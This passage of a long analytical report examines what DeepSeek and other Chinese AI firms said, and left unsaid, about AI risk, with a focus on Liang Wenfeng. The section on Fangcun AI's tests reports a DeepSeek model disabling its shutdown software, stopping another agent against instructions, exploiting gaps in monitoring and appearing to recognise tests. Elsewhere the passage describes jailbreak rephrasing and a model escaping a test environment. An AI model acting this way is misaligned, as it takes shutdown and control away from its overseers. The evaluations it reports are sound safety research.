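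The accusation had some basis, because Amodei openly wanted to hold China back. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, a US institute, raised a fair question in comments to The Korea Times: if the United States wants China to cooperate on safety while denying it the best chips, what would that cooperation involve?

Chinese officials and editors did not deny the danger, however. The government published its own text on recursive self-improvement the same day Guo complained of fearmongering. According to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* (2026), the Global Times editorial argued that shutting China out would increase the "risks of loss of control". China Daily's editorial called for the two countries to work together wherever neither could manage the consequences alone. They objected to Amodei's conclusions that developers should slow down and that China was part of the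 threat.

A Chinese executive could therefore safely say that AI might escape human control and that countries, including China, should manage the risk together. Calling for a slowdown had become much harder, because it meant siding with a man the Foreign Ministry had just rebuked. It would have been especially awkward for DeepSeek, which Anthropic had accused in February 2026 of using fraudulent accounts to train its models on the answers of Anthropic's model Claude, a practice known as distillation. A DeepSeek engineer rejected the call to slow down and said he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable, according to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*.

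Kanchwala reports in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* that Chinese AI experts took a similar position in December, rejecting a slowdown but supporting safety measures. Their position closely matches the official line, but that doesn't prove they were following it. A company trying to catch up has an obvious commercial reason to oppose a slowdown, and Chinese developers would probably have opposed this one even if their government had said nothing.

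Companies could still discuss AI risk after the attack on Amodei. DeepSeek published its release policy less than three months later, and it covers loss of human control along with cyberattacks and chemical and biological risks. Clubic, a French technology site, saw the policy as a real change after Beijing's accusations of alarmism that autumn.

### What the dates can show

The symposium's effect is easiest to isolate between 17 February and 25 April 2025, when founders had Xi's assurances about business but no new statement from him on AI risk. The remarks that stand out from those weeks are Qi Xiangdong's warning of a "cyberattack explosion", Lei Jun's proposal on faked faces and voices, and Joe Tsai's comment on a data-centre bubble. The symposium isn't needed to explain any of them, since Qi and Lei were returning to earlier concerns and Tsai was talking about investment.

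Another founder may have spoken about catastrophic risk in those weeks at an event that drew little attention. The period was also short. A cautious founder might well have waited a few months to see whether the new warmth would last, and by then the study session had already taken place.

For later statements, both possible causes are in the past:

| Statement | Time since the symposium | Time since the latest official text described above |
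|---|---|---|
| Qi Xiangdong on a "cyberattack explosion", 4 March 2025 | 15 days | Almost 6 months (first framework) |
| Qi Xiangdong on overdependence on AI, 29 April 2025 | 10 weeks | 4 days (study session) |
| Ren Zhengfei on jobs and the pace of automation, November 2025 | 9 months | 2 months (second framework) |
| Kai-Fu Lee on safety mechanisms outside the model, 4 February 2026 | Almost 12 months | Almost 5 months (second framework) |
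| Yao Shunyu on hacking and biology, November 2026 | 21 months | About 2 months (summit) |
| DeepSeek's release policy, 3 December 2026 | 21 months | Almost 10 weeks (summit) |

At first sight, the table suggests that official wording did more than the symposium to make room for executives to speak, especially about jobs. In September 2025 the second framework predicted a sharp fall in demand for labour, and two months later both Ren and DeepSeek's Chen Deli spoke publicly about AI and work, a subject Beijing had long discouraged. Ren's question about AI that could "recreate itself" also fits, since he asked it in October 2024, a month after the first framework listed self-copying AI among the risks.

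However, new official texts appeared so often that many remarks would have followed one closely by chance. About 250 of the 587 days between the study session and DeepSeek's policy fell within two months of one of these texts, so a remark on a randomly chosen day would have had a better than 40 percent chance of looking like a prompt response. None of these speakers has said that an official document encouraged him.

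The speakers' identities are better evidence than the timing of their remarks. Neither Lee nor the founder of Moonshot AI attended the symposium, yet Lee's remarks and Moonshot's limits on its model's hacking abilities were at least as serious as anything the attendees said after meeting Xi. An invitation cannot explain this, but official texts could, because they were available to everyone. No founder who attended is known to have named a danger afterwards that officials had not already named, which also suggests that the official texts mattered more. The symposium was meant as a signal to the whole private sector, so it might still have reassured founders who were not invited, but this is almost impossible to test.

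Some people raised serious dangers before there was any official wording to repeat. Ren discussed limits on research at Davos in 2020, and Pony Ma wrote of "huge pain" in August 2023. In July 2023, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a collection from the US non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI 2026), quotes his remarks. As an academic at a state institution, Zeng had less to lose than a founder. But Zhipu, a company, signed international commitments on catastrophic risk in May 2024, two months before the Central Committee's decision. A larger group of Chinese developers signed their own safety commitments that December, after the decision but before the symposium. Official wording probably made such statements easier but was not necessary for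 them.

Events outside politics also make the timing harder to interpret. Xi's July 2026 speech came in the same week as the first news of the attack on Hugging Face, and a wave of AI-driven cyberattacks followed. When Tencent, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek became more careful that autumn, they had a new official line to cite, but they had also just seen what AI agents could do. Either or both could have changed their behaviour.

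On balance, official wording explains the pattern better than the symposium, mainly because people who had never met Xi spoke at least as openly as those who had. It explains DeepSeek's timing less well. The company could have cited an official text from September 2024 on loss of control and another from September 2025 on the misuse of open models, but it waited until December 2026 to publish its policy.

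## What has DeepSeek said about the risks of AI?

DeepSeek made some statements about risk before its release policy of December 2026. The company signed an industry pledge, reported safety tests of R1 in a scientific journal and sent a researcher to a government-organised conference, where he warned about jobs. Liang also spoke to investors for hours in a closed meeting that later leaked, and one of his engineers published his own views.

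These people spoke with very different degrees of authority:

| Date | Statement | Who stood behind it | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Interview with 36Kr | Liang, on the record | Research, prices and open source |
| December 2024 | AI Safety Commitments | The company, with 16 others | Testing for severe threats, openness about models' limits |
| September 2025 | Paper on R1 in *Nature* | DeepSeek's researchers, including Liang | Harmful answers and misuse of open models |
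| November 2025 | Remarks at Wuzhen | Chen Deli, representing the company | Lost jobs and social upheaval |
| May 2026 | Meeting with investors | Liang, in private; nobody has authenticated the transcript | AGI, chips and business |
| September 2026 | Post on WeChat | Liu Shengyu, in a personal capacity | One company controlling AGI |

### Liang's interviews of 2023 and 2024

Before DeepSeek became famous, Liang gave two long interviews to 36Kr, a Chinese business and technology outlet. The first, in 2023, presented High-Flyer as a "stealth AI giant" moving into large models. Lily Yu, who wrote the second in July 2024, remembered the first for its motto about being "insanely ambitious" and "insanely sincere".

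The second interview followed the price war that V2 had started. Liang told Yu that DeepSeek's goal was AGI, so it designed new model structures while most Chinese companies copied Llama, Meta's open model. He estimated that Chinese developers needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed half of that gap to the design and training of the models and half to inefficient use of data. He wanted China to contribute its own inventions after decades of relying on other people's.

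Yu asked whether DeepSeek would eventually close its models, as OpenAI and the French company Mistral had done. Liang said it would not. He thought a closed model gave a company only a temporary advantage and that DeepSeek's lasting strength was its team. He said that releasing models and publishing papers "do not cost us anything" and that both earned the company respect.

He was considering what DeepSeek might lose and did not mention what strangers might do with a capable model. The question gave him a chance to do so, since OpenAI had cited both safety and competition when it kept the details of GPT-4 secret. ChinaTalk's translators noticed that DeepSeek's mission statement also left out safety and the stakes for humanity, mentioning only "unraveling the mystery of AGI with curiosity".

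Yu's questions were about business and research, so the interview is weak evidence of what Liang thought about the dangers of AI. It does show that he had promised open weights without conditions, and he would have to break that promise if he later decided that a model was too dangerous to publish.

### The commitments of December 2024

Five months later, DeepSeek made its first formal promise about serious risks. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, lists it among the 17 Chinese companies that signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The signatories promised several things:

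- to carry out red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, in order to find severe threats
- to be open about what their most advanced models can and cannot do
- to set up internal structures responsible for the security of those models
- to protect data and critical infrastructure
- to take suitable safety measures in open-source projects.

The last promise mattered most for DeepSeek, whose international success depended on open weights. But the signatories did not say which measures would be suitable.

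Singer compared the text with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that Zhipu had signed in Seoul that May. Much of the language is similar and some is identical, so he thought the Seoul document had probably inspired the Chinese one. The largest difference is that the Seoul signatories had to set red lines, whereas the Chinese commitments focus on testing, security and disclosure. DeepSeek could therefore meet its commitments without saying what would make it withhold a model. It first stated such conditions publicly two years later, in its release policy.

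Singer suggested that Beijing may have found red lines too restrictive when it wanted to show that it welcomed AI and would not repeat the heavy regulation of the crackdown. If he is right, the government's effort to reassure business made the pledge weaker on catastrophic risk.

The pledge was voluntary but had official backing. A think tank under the industry ministry announced it, and an industry alliance guided by the ministry had led the work. Earlier recommendations from the same alliance had contributed to binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Signing meant joining competitors in a project the government supported, which took much less courage than a warning from a single founder would. Still, two months before Xi received Liang at the symposium, DeepSeek had promised to look for severe threats.

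DeepSeek's models did not yet offer much protection. Singer noted that users could easily jailbreak an earlier model by wording their requests to get around its refusals. The model had reportedly given one user a recipe for methamphetamine.

### The months after the symposium

According to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral, DeepSeek's representatives made only one public appearance between the excitement over R1 in January 2025 and November of that year. Liang attended Xi's February symposium but gave no speech. Neither he nor the company commented publicly on its success, and they skipped China's major technology conferences.

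The company kept publishing technical work. In August it announced a model optimised for Chinese chips, which sent Chinese chipmakers' shares up, and in September it released an experimental version of V3 that was cheaper to train and better at handling long texts. Its researchers preferred to communicate through technical publications, and DeepSeek's next statement about risk also came in one.

### The *Nature* paper and the unpublished tests

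In September 2025 *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on R1. Liang was the corresponding author, the person who answers for a paper after publication. The paper was the company's first peer-reviewed description of its models' risks. tech360.tv's *DeepSeek Warns of AI Model ‘Jailbreak’ Risks* (2025) summarises the results, drawing on reporting by the South China Morning Post.

DeepSeek's researchers ran six standard safety benchmarks. R1 and V3 both scored slightly above average in a comparison that included OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The team also ran red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to produce harmful speech, based on a framework from Anthropic.

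R1 did worse on 1,120 questions that DeepSeek had written itself. The researchers rated it "relatively unsafe" when they switched off an external "risk control" mechanism. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests and also place a filter around it to catch what the training misses. R1's good behaviour depended partly on the filter. DeepSeek can run such a filter on its own servers, but anyone who downloads the weights gets only the model and has to build a filter separately.

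Jailbreaks made every model in the comparison give harmful answers much more often. A user who wants to make a petrol bomb, for example, might ask for a detailed history of the Molotov cocktail. The researchers judged R1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 the most vulnerable because their weights are open.

Liang and his co-authors acknowledged that open sharing "also introduces potential risks of misuse". They advised developers who build services on open models to "adopt comparable risk control measures". An honest company might well follow that advice, but a criminal who wants the harmful answers has no reason to, and the paper offered no measure that would stop him. Even so, Liang, who had earlier told Yu that DeepSeek lost nothing through open source, had now signed a paper acknowledging that it could harm other people.

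The paper came out within days of the second AI Safety Governance Framework, in which Chinese standards experts warned that open models could help criminals. Peer review usually takes months, so DeepSeek's researchers had probably written most of the safety material before the framework appeared. The framework is therefore unlikely to be what made the admission safe.

DeepSeek was not visibly punished for the paper, which *Nature* had featured on its cover. Chinese social media users celebrated it and praised DeepSeek as the first large-language-model company to pass peer review. Fang Liang, an expert member of the industry alliance behind the 2024 commitments, said the new details were more "granular" than before. He thought other Chinese companies might become more open about safety if they wanted to publish in leading journals.

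The tests in *Nature* were mostly about harmful answers and did not settle whether R1 could give serious help with a weapon or a large cyberattack, or whether it might resist human control. tech360.tv also reported that DeepSeek had already evaluated its models for "frontier risks", the most serious category. The company had not published the results, so outsiders could not judge which dangers it had tested for, how hard the tests were or whether any model had come close to failing. If the report is accurate, DeepSeek had looked into at least some of these dangers and was paying more attention to catastrophic risk than its public statements suggested.

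On 30 September the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its own evaluation of DeepSeek's models, including their weakness to jailbreaks. The most secure DeepSeek model tested, an updated version of R1, complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models (NIST, 2025). Downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000 percent since January.

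NIST, as a US government agency, has an interest in showing that Chinese models are unsafe, and it also criticised DeepSeek's models for echoing Communist Party narratives. But its finding on jailbreaks agrees with what DeepSeek had just published about R1. NIST's figures also suggest that the gap with American models was far larger under attack than DeepSeek's benchmark averages imply.

### Chen Deli at Wuzhen

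DeepSeek returned to public events on 7 November 2025, when senior researcher Chen Deli spoke at the government-organised World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. He shared the stage with the chief executives of five other companies. DeepSeek had sent Chen to represent it, so his remarks carry more weight than an employee's private opinion.

Chen was asked a friendly question about DeepSeek's worldwide success and how its open-source approach would help AI to progress. He replied that AI could be a great help to people in the short term, then raised its dangers unprompted. According to TechCentral, he said that in 5 to 10 years AI might be good enough to take over some human work and put jobs at risk. In 10 to 20 years it could take over the rest, and society "could face a massive challenge". By then, he said, technology companies would need to act as a "defender".

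He called himself "extremely positive about the technology" but took a negative view of what it could do to society. He said AI companies had to be aware of these risks. He did not say what a defender would do, which could be anything from warning the public to slowing the introduction of AI. He also did not announce any step that DeepSeek itself would take.

Chen warned about employment and social order. He said that machines doing all human work would change society profoundly, but he did not discuss weapons, cyberattacks or AI that escapes human control. He still went further in one respect than the *Nature* paper, which treated harm as the result of users misusing a model. Chen described harm that would follow if AI worked as intended and companies adopted it everywhere.

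### Liang's meeting with investors

Liang did not mean to publish the longest statement attributed to him. On 20 May 2026, he spent about four hours in an online meeting with investors in DeepSeek's first funding round. The host said Liang had shared sensitive information and asked the investors not to pass it on or circulate recordings. In July, a PDF presented as the transcript spread across the Chinese internet. Momentum Asia translated some of the questions and answers and cautioned that Liang had not confirmed the recording. A longer Chinese version, labelled complete, carried a similar notice.

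A search of that Chinese text for the vocabulary of AI danger finds very little:

- *Anquan* (safety or security) does not occur.
- *Shikong*, loss of control, does not occur either. When Liang talks about control, he means control of costs.
- *Fengxian*, risk, occurs four times. He uses it once to explain why DeepSeek charges enough to recover the cost of its equipment within ten months. The other three uses concern whether his staff will stay. He called their departure the biggest risk the company faced, and said the share options from the funding round had largely removed it.

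The words for danger, misuse and alignment are also missing. The text contains obvious transcription errors and a gap where Liang's connection failed, so it could have lost a sentence by accident, but it is less likely to have lost an entire subject.

Liang had many chances to raise the risks of AI, especially when he described how AI would come to improve itself. He said models had first learned to reason in writing and, in 2026, were learning to work as agents. Next they would have to master continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience as a new employee does. After that, a model could do everything a person can and could develop its own successor. Robots would come last, because by then models could do most of the work of designing them.

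He called the point where a model improves itself a "singularity", then corrected himself and said the process would be gradual. In Momentum Asia's translation, he says it has "no critical point, but it is non-linear", because AI can speed up research on AI. DeepSeek was already working towards this. It meant its models to be useful to its own researchers first and to customers second, since that was the fastest way to AGI. He said the models could only help people for now and did not work autonomously.

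He liked this sequence because it would save effort. He thought building robots without AI's help would be exhausting, whereas his order of steps would let DeepSeek's staff avoid overtime. He did not ask whether people would still understand a model that was designing its successor, or be able to stop it. Four months later, China's own safety framework said the same process might exceed human control.

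Liang was just as brief about jobs. He said AI could replace everyone if it could spend two months learning a company's business, as a new employee does. Chen had called that prospect a massive challenge for society, but Liang mentioned it only to explain what today's models still lacked.

He was as confident about open source as he had been in 2024. He expected to publish even DeepSeek's strongest models, because he saw no advantage in keeping them closed, and said the public would get the same versions the company ran itself. He was concerned that others might set the models up badly and get poor results or high costs, but not that they would use them to compete with him. The misuse he and his co-authors had acknowledged in *Nature* did not come up. The only fault in the models' behaviour he discussed was hallucination, the tendency to state false things as fact, which he classed as a product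 problem that was not a priority.

Liang returned repeatedly to one moral idea, which he called restraint, by which he meant restraint about money. He said AI might one day account for 10 or 20 percent of the economy, but a company that tried to take 5 percent for itself would lose to one content with 1 percent. OpenAI, he said, had begun by believing it could monopolise the field and would face one challenger after another. He concluded that DeepSeek should make a reasonable profit, share its technology and leave most applications to others. He said the company had started out with great goodwill towards the world, and he described its low prices and open models as ways of acting on that goodwill.

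The audience partly explains the omissions. The investors asked about research, chips, staff and future profits, and none of their questions in the transcript concerns the dangers of AI. A founder raising money has little reason to bring up those dangers himself. But Liang did not avoid every awkward subject, and told the same investors that DeepSeek could buy noncompliant chips. If the transcript is genuine, he did not think his investors needed to hear about catastrophic risk, even when explaining how a model might one day build the next one.

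### The suspended funding round

The leak disrupted DeepSeek's fundraising. Within weeks of closing its first funding round, the company had started on a second, hoping to raise at least 10 billion yuan at a valuation of at least 480 billion yuan. Some investors expected to sign within days when DeepSeek told them verbally that it was suspending the deal, according to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, a Bloomberg report of 25 July (Fan and Li, 2026).

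Their unnamed sources said the suspension stemmed partly from Liang's frustration at online reports about his remarks. DeepSeek might resume the round later, and it was unclear whether the company had informed every prospective investor. Bloomberg had not verified the transcript, and DeepSeek did not immediately answer questions about it. The suspension is consistent with the leaked remarks being real, because a founder would be less likely to halt a deal over a complete invention. But he might also halt one over a distorted or partly false account, so the suspension does not prove that the transcript is authentic.

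The remarks that attracted attention were about DeepSeek's reliance on Nvidia's chips and China's continuing lag behind the United States, and the affair had nothing to do with AI danger. Fan and Li did not indicate that officials had ordered the suspension, so the suspension is not evidence of punishment for speech.

### An engineer's post on who should control AGI

Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek engineer, was much blunter than his employer. He writes kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. On 13 September 2026, after the company released V4.1 Flash, he published an essay on his personal WeChat account about living alongside AI with superhuman abilities. Zhang (2026) translated parts of it for ChinaTalk in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*.

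Liu expected AI to write kernels as well as he could within six months to a year. He kept working on AI because he thought that if he slowed down, or even sabotaged the training of DeepSeek's models, other companies would carry on and AI would still end his career. With everyone so determined to destroy themselves, he wrote, "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too."

This is a familiar argument in the AI industry. Each developer may dislike the speed of the race, but none gains much by dropping out alone. Liu offered it as a reason to continue, but it could also support an agreement to slow everyone down.

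He saw two possible futures. In one, which he called communism, AI makes production so efficient that living standards rise for everyone. The other resembles the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, in which a few technology companies hold most of the resources. A tiny minority would have the most advanced AI, and everyone else would have weak versions. He distrusted Anthropic and OpenAI because he feared this second future. He wrote that letting Anthropic control AGI would be as serious as letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies.

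The comparison drew wide attention to the post, which passed 100,000 views within two days, according to the Korean outlet iNews24. On 15 September Liu wrote in a second post that the first was not meant to attack Anthropic and gave only his personal view. Zhang reported that DeepSeek neither endorsed the essay nor asked Liu to remove it, and the news site Arab48 noted that the company had taken no public position on slowing down AI development.

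Liu, who feared monopoly, and Liang, who talked of restraint, both thought that no single company should keep the gains from AI. Liang presented this to investors as a rule of business, while Liu used it to warn about power. Liu's preferred remedy was open and cheap AI, which was also what his employer sold. In the passages Zhang translated, he did not discuss how publishing a very capable model might help an attacker.

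The essay is still useful evidence of how freely people at Chinese AI companies can discuss AI risk. A DeepSeek employee wrote publicly that the industry was caught in a self-destructive race, and several Chinese outlets, including the state-owned Yicai, covered him sympathetically. It must have helped that he mainly criticized an American company that Chinese officials were attacking the same week. His only open reference to censorship concerned politics. After describing the communist future, he broke off because he was "worried this won't clear the censors otherwise".

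### Fangcun AI's tests

A month later, Fangcun AI, a Beijing AI-safety organisation whose core members come from Tsinghua University, published a more detailed account of how a DeepSeek model behaves than the company had. It ran 34 evaluations on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017, released on 17 October 2026, to test whether the model, acting as an agent, would go beyond a user's instructions, evade human oversight or manipulate people. Reuters called the report an unusual public assessment of a domestic model by a Chinese group, in The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*.

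Fangcun used the public interface and said it had received no money, free computing power or special access from DeepSeek. The tests ran from 4 to 25 October. They began almost two weeks before the new version came out, so the earliest runs presumably covered the older V4 systems that Fangcun used for comparison.

The new version did better than those older systems in several tests, including scenarios that gave the model an incentive to commit blackmail, gave it access to potentially dangerous tools or explicitly told it to allow its own shutdown. DeepSeek had evidently improved the model's behaviour, whether or not it had said much about how.

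When the model received only a warning that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent.

A model could behave like this without any wish to survive, because it may treat the shutdown as an obstacle to its task. Fangcun's researchers wrote that "its drive to finish the job can still override caution". One clear instruction removed most of the problem in these tests, but an operator has to know that the instruction is necessary. A safeguard that fails in two tests out of a hundred would also still fail often in a heavily used model. Fangcun said this model had processed about 33.6 trillion tokens, the small units of text that models read and write, on the platform OpenRouter in the week after its release.

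The model also broke rules in longer tasks. In one, it stopped another AI agent's program to free up memory, although it had been told not to interfere with that agent. According to The Straits Times, the model could also exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions. These are small examples of the loss of control that Chinese officials had described in general terms, and they came from a model anyone could use. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

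Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. The 39 percent figure could be too low if the model therefore behaved better than it would in ordinary use, or too high if it treated the scenario as a game with no real consequences.

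## Why did DeepSeek say so little?

DeepSeek's lack of comment on Fangcun's tests was typical of the company. In January 2025 it did not respond to a Reuters request to interview Liang, according to Fidelity. A month later, The Star noted that the company was saying nothing about its team, internal structure or research schedule. NDTV's *Who Is The Mysterious Founder Of China's DeepSeek* (2025) reported that by May the company rarely answered questions about Liang, citing his privacy. Thorbecke observed that DeepSeek did not publish long policy manifestos or parade its executives at global summits.

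DeepSeek was quiet about nearly everything, so a reason for not discussing the dangers of AI would leave most of its silence unexplained. It told the press and the public almost nothing but was open with developers. In late February 2025 it released three sets of infrastructure code, and the same month it published figures on R1's earnings, which ChinaTalk put at US$562,027 on an average day. It later published safety tests of R1 in *Nature* but did not release its frontier-risk evaluation. If the leaked transcript is genuine, Liang spoke to investors for four hours without mentioning the dangers of AI.

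These silences may have different causes. Shyness can explain why a founder gives no interviews, but not why his company publishes one set of test results and withholds another. Six explanations are worth testing, and each leads to different expectations:

| Explanation | What one would expect if it were the main cause |
|---|---|
| The founder's reserve | Silence on nearly every subject, beginning before February 2025 |
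| Political exposure | More caution after the symposium, and warnings only on occasions officials had approved |
| Confidentiality | Internal tests with unpublished results, at DeepSeek and at other Chinese companies |
| Fear of foreign bans or of harm to open weights | Silence above all about the misuse of open models |
| Fear of monopoly | Public criticism of companies that want to control AI |
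| Limited resources and low priority | Little interest in the subject even in private, and weak safeguards |

### Silence and internal work

A company can study a danger without talking about it. When DeepSeek published its release policy, 刘 (2026) began a Yicai report, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, by remarking that DeepSeek, too, had started to pay attention to the risk of losing control of AI, but the company had probably started at least a year earlier. *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, by Chang and Hsiao, says the South China Morning Post had learned from unnamed sources that DeepSeek had quietly completed its frontier-risk evaluation. Its scope and timing remained unknown.

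Fangcun's tests are further evidence that DeepSeek worked on safety internally. In these tests, V4.1 was substantially safer than earlier DeepSeek models and close to or level with leading closed models in several areas, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*. Part of the gain may be a by-product of training the model to follow instructions better, but a company that ignored safety would be unlikely to get such results.

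DeepSeek apparently did some safety work but told the public little about it, so its silence is poor evidence that it did none. The work did not prevent serious misuse. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries, as Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

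### A founder who avoided attention

The simplest explanation is that Liang dislikes publicity and built a company that did not need it. His hedge fund funded DeepSeek until 2026, so he had no outside investors to impress, and low prices and free model weights attracted developers without advertising. Two weeks before the symposium, Wanning Sun (2025) called him "media-shy" in *What does the man behind DeepSeek want* and noted that he remained low-key even as a national hero.

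Liang was reserved before he was famous. Yu's July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, introduces the company as "the most discreet" of China's seven large-model start-ups. Liang also discouraged publicity for his staff. According to ChinaTalk, he wanted no heroism or glorification of individual researchers and insisted to investors that DeepSeek consisted of regular people.

Three of China's four leading developers of open models attended the AGI-Next conference in January 2026. The fourth, DeepSeek, stayed away "for reasons everyone knows". ChinaTalk's translators took this to mean that the team was busy finishing a new model.

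Liang was unusually quiet even for a Chinese AI founder. Some observers see his silence as normal for the industry, and OODA Loop's *DeepSeek’s Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence* describes Chinese AI founders as tending to avoid the media and put all their energy into building models. That description is too broad, since Kai-Fu Lee went on television and Zhipu's founder brought the AGI-Next speakers together.

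The reserve explanation fits well with the timing and the range of subjects DeepSeek avoided. It fits poorly with the investor meeting, where Liang talked at length about chips, staff, rivals and the route to AGI. It also doesn't fit easily with Chen Deli's appearance at Wuzhen in November 2025. The moderator had praised DeepSeek and asked how openness could help society, so a company that only wanted to avoid attention could have accepted the compliment. According to Geopolitechs' *Full Transcript*, Chen instead replied that technology companies would have to act as "whistleblowers" about lost jobs and, within 10 to 20 years, as "guardians of humanity". He added that this was not alarmism.

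### The risk of speaking for the country

People who stress politics argue that silence was the safest course for Liang, because a national champion's founder cannot speak only for himself. If he said that a Chinese model could help someone build a weapon, foreign governments might treat it as an admission by China, and officials at home might ask why he had embarrassed them. A warning could also look like a comment on policy, because the state was promoting his technology.

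ChinaTalk comes closest to this view. It describes DeepSeek as a symbol of the race between the United States and China, and thinks Liang tries to shape how the company is portrayed at home in order to shield it. It also thinks he has "somewhat settled into the national-champion role", with phrases such as "historic mission" slipping into his remarks about Chinese hardware, though he doesn't want to be a proud part of "China, Inc." But it thinks he pays less attention to the political climate than other Chinese technology founders do, which suggests that fear of officials was not his main motive.

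Liang may also have said little because he feared that powerful opponents would use his words against him. In the version of the transcript annotated in *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng’s Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point* (Wu 2026), he says that not everyone wants DeepSeek to succeed because it has "harmed many other people's interests".

Even a careful executive could not easily tell how officials would take a remark about catastrophic risk. Specialists in DigiChina's forum on Xi's July 2026 speech looked for clues in single phrases. His distinction between "inherent and secondary risks" might mean that he worried about flaws in the models themselves. But an essay in the Party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, suggested a broader idea of human control that included preserving human judgement. If experts could not settle which he meant, a founder who repeated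 Xi's words could not be sure how an official would understand them.

Chen's remarks partly support this explanation and partly weaken it. He spoke at a government-organised event, and he blamed the coming upheaval on companies that profit by replacing workers, without criticising the state. Both fit a cautious company. But he chose to talk about jobs, the subject Thorbecke says Beijing had spent years trying to bury. Although the second safety framework had recently made jobs easier to discuss, a company guided mainly by fear of officials would more likely have picked fraud or cyberattacks, which the government discussed openly.

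Comparing DeepSeek with other companies under the same government also weakens the political explanation. Tencent's chief scientist warned in November 2026 that AI models would soon be able to do real harm, and Tencent had at least as much to lose as DeepSeek. According to Ding and Anderson, Zhipu (known internationally as Z.AI) carried out security reviews and alerted organisations to weaknesses in their systems before it released the weights of GLM-5.3 that August. The comparison is imperfect because DeepSeek's symbolic position was special, but it shows that the state had not silenced the whole industry.

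The largest problem with attributing Liang's silence to political pressure is that he gave his last known interview before he was famous and before he met the premier or Xi. Pressure may have kept him quiet, especially if officials did tell DeepSeek to clear media contacts, but it cannot have made him reserved in the first place.

### Confidential test results

Political exposure explains why DeepSeek's executives said little in public better than it explains why an evaluation went unpublished. Chinese developers had no known legal duty to publish frontier-risk results, and the commitments DeepSeek signed in December 2024 were voluntary. A company will tend to keep its results private if publishing them brings trouble and nobody requires it.

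Sarah Sun, who runs the AI Governance Exchange, a non-profit in Singapore, holds a version of this view. Chang and Hsiao report her as saying that US companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish risk assessments partly because this helps them raise money. In China, she argued, a model with a reputation for being risky has more difficulty winning acceptance from regulators and investors. Publishing such assessments could therefore harm a Chinese company.

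Only the half of her argument about regulators fits DeepSeek in 2025. The company did not seek outside money until April 2026, so it had no investors to frighten when it reportedly completed the evaluation.

More specifically, officials might want the results of hacking evaluations kept private because they show how useful a model would be to an attacker, including a state. Charles Li of the security group TeamT5 told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly treats these abilities as strategic assets as Chinese models close the gap with American ones. Foreign governments would learn from a detailed public report how strong those abilities were. Applying Li's point to the 2025 evaluation is an inference, since he was speaking more than a year later about a draft export ban.

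The authorities did not forbid all such publications. In published research, the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory discussed updated versions of V3 and R1 by name and warned that AI systems might copy themselves to other machines without human oversight. Fangcun later published its own tests of a DeepSeek model, and the state-run Global Times ran a friendly interview with Fangcun's leaders. Li Xiaojian, Fangcun's chief executive, was careful to tell the paper that the results did not mean his team had found problems "specific to DeepSeek".

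These outside testers had no model of their own to sell and no regulator to answer to. DeepSeek had both, yet it published unflattering findings about harmful answers and jailbreaks in *Nature* while withholding results on the gravest dangers. Confidentiality is the best explanation for why it published some results and withheld others, although the evidence for it is one newspaper's unnamed sources and experts' general remarks.

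### Bans abroad and the defence of open weights

DeepSeek also had commercial reasons to avoid the subject. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reported that within weeks of R1's success Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea had blocked or banned access to DeepSeek's app on government devices. National security was the main concern. If DeepSeek had admitted that its models might help terrorists or hackers, it would have given foreign governments another argument for a ban.

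Open weights made such an admission more awkward. If a company says a model is dangerous, people will ask why it is giving the model away, and it cannot promise to watch for misuse. An honest discussion of the danger could lead DeepSeek to withhold its best models, though Liang had promised in 2024 not to close them.

If this fear had been the main cause, DeepSeek should have said least about the misuse of open models. Yet it had acknowledged that danger in English, under Liang's name, in *Nature*, one of the world's most widely read scientific journals.

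DeepSeek would also have hidden little by staying silent, since outsiders can test an open model at any time. The US government did so in September 2025. Ding and Anderson mention a similar case, in which Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 broke out of a testing environment at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

By late 2026, open-weight models faced possible restrictions from Beijing as well as from foreign governments. DigiChina's forum mentioned media reports of possible restrictions on access to Chinese open models. In October the Commerce Ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. Its draft would also allow limits on the overseas use of language models that officials deem "world-leading". A developer that boasted about its model's hacking ability, or disclosed it candidly, might lose the right to offer the model abroad.

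If DeepSeek feared for open weights, it should have become even quieter at that point. Instead, it published its release policy, in which it defended them. Alibaba had gone further and released the latest version of its main Qwen model without the weights. Once officials and the public were already worried, a company could protect open release better by stating its conditions for it than by saying nothing. Fear for open weights may therefore have encouraged silence in 2025 and disclosure in 2026. But an explanation that fits both is hard to test, and no one at DeepSeek is on record as reasoning this way.

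### Fear of monopoly

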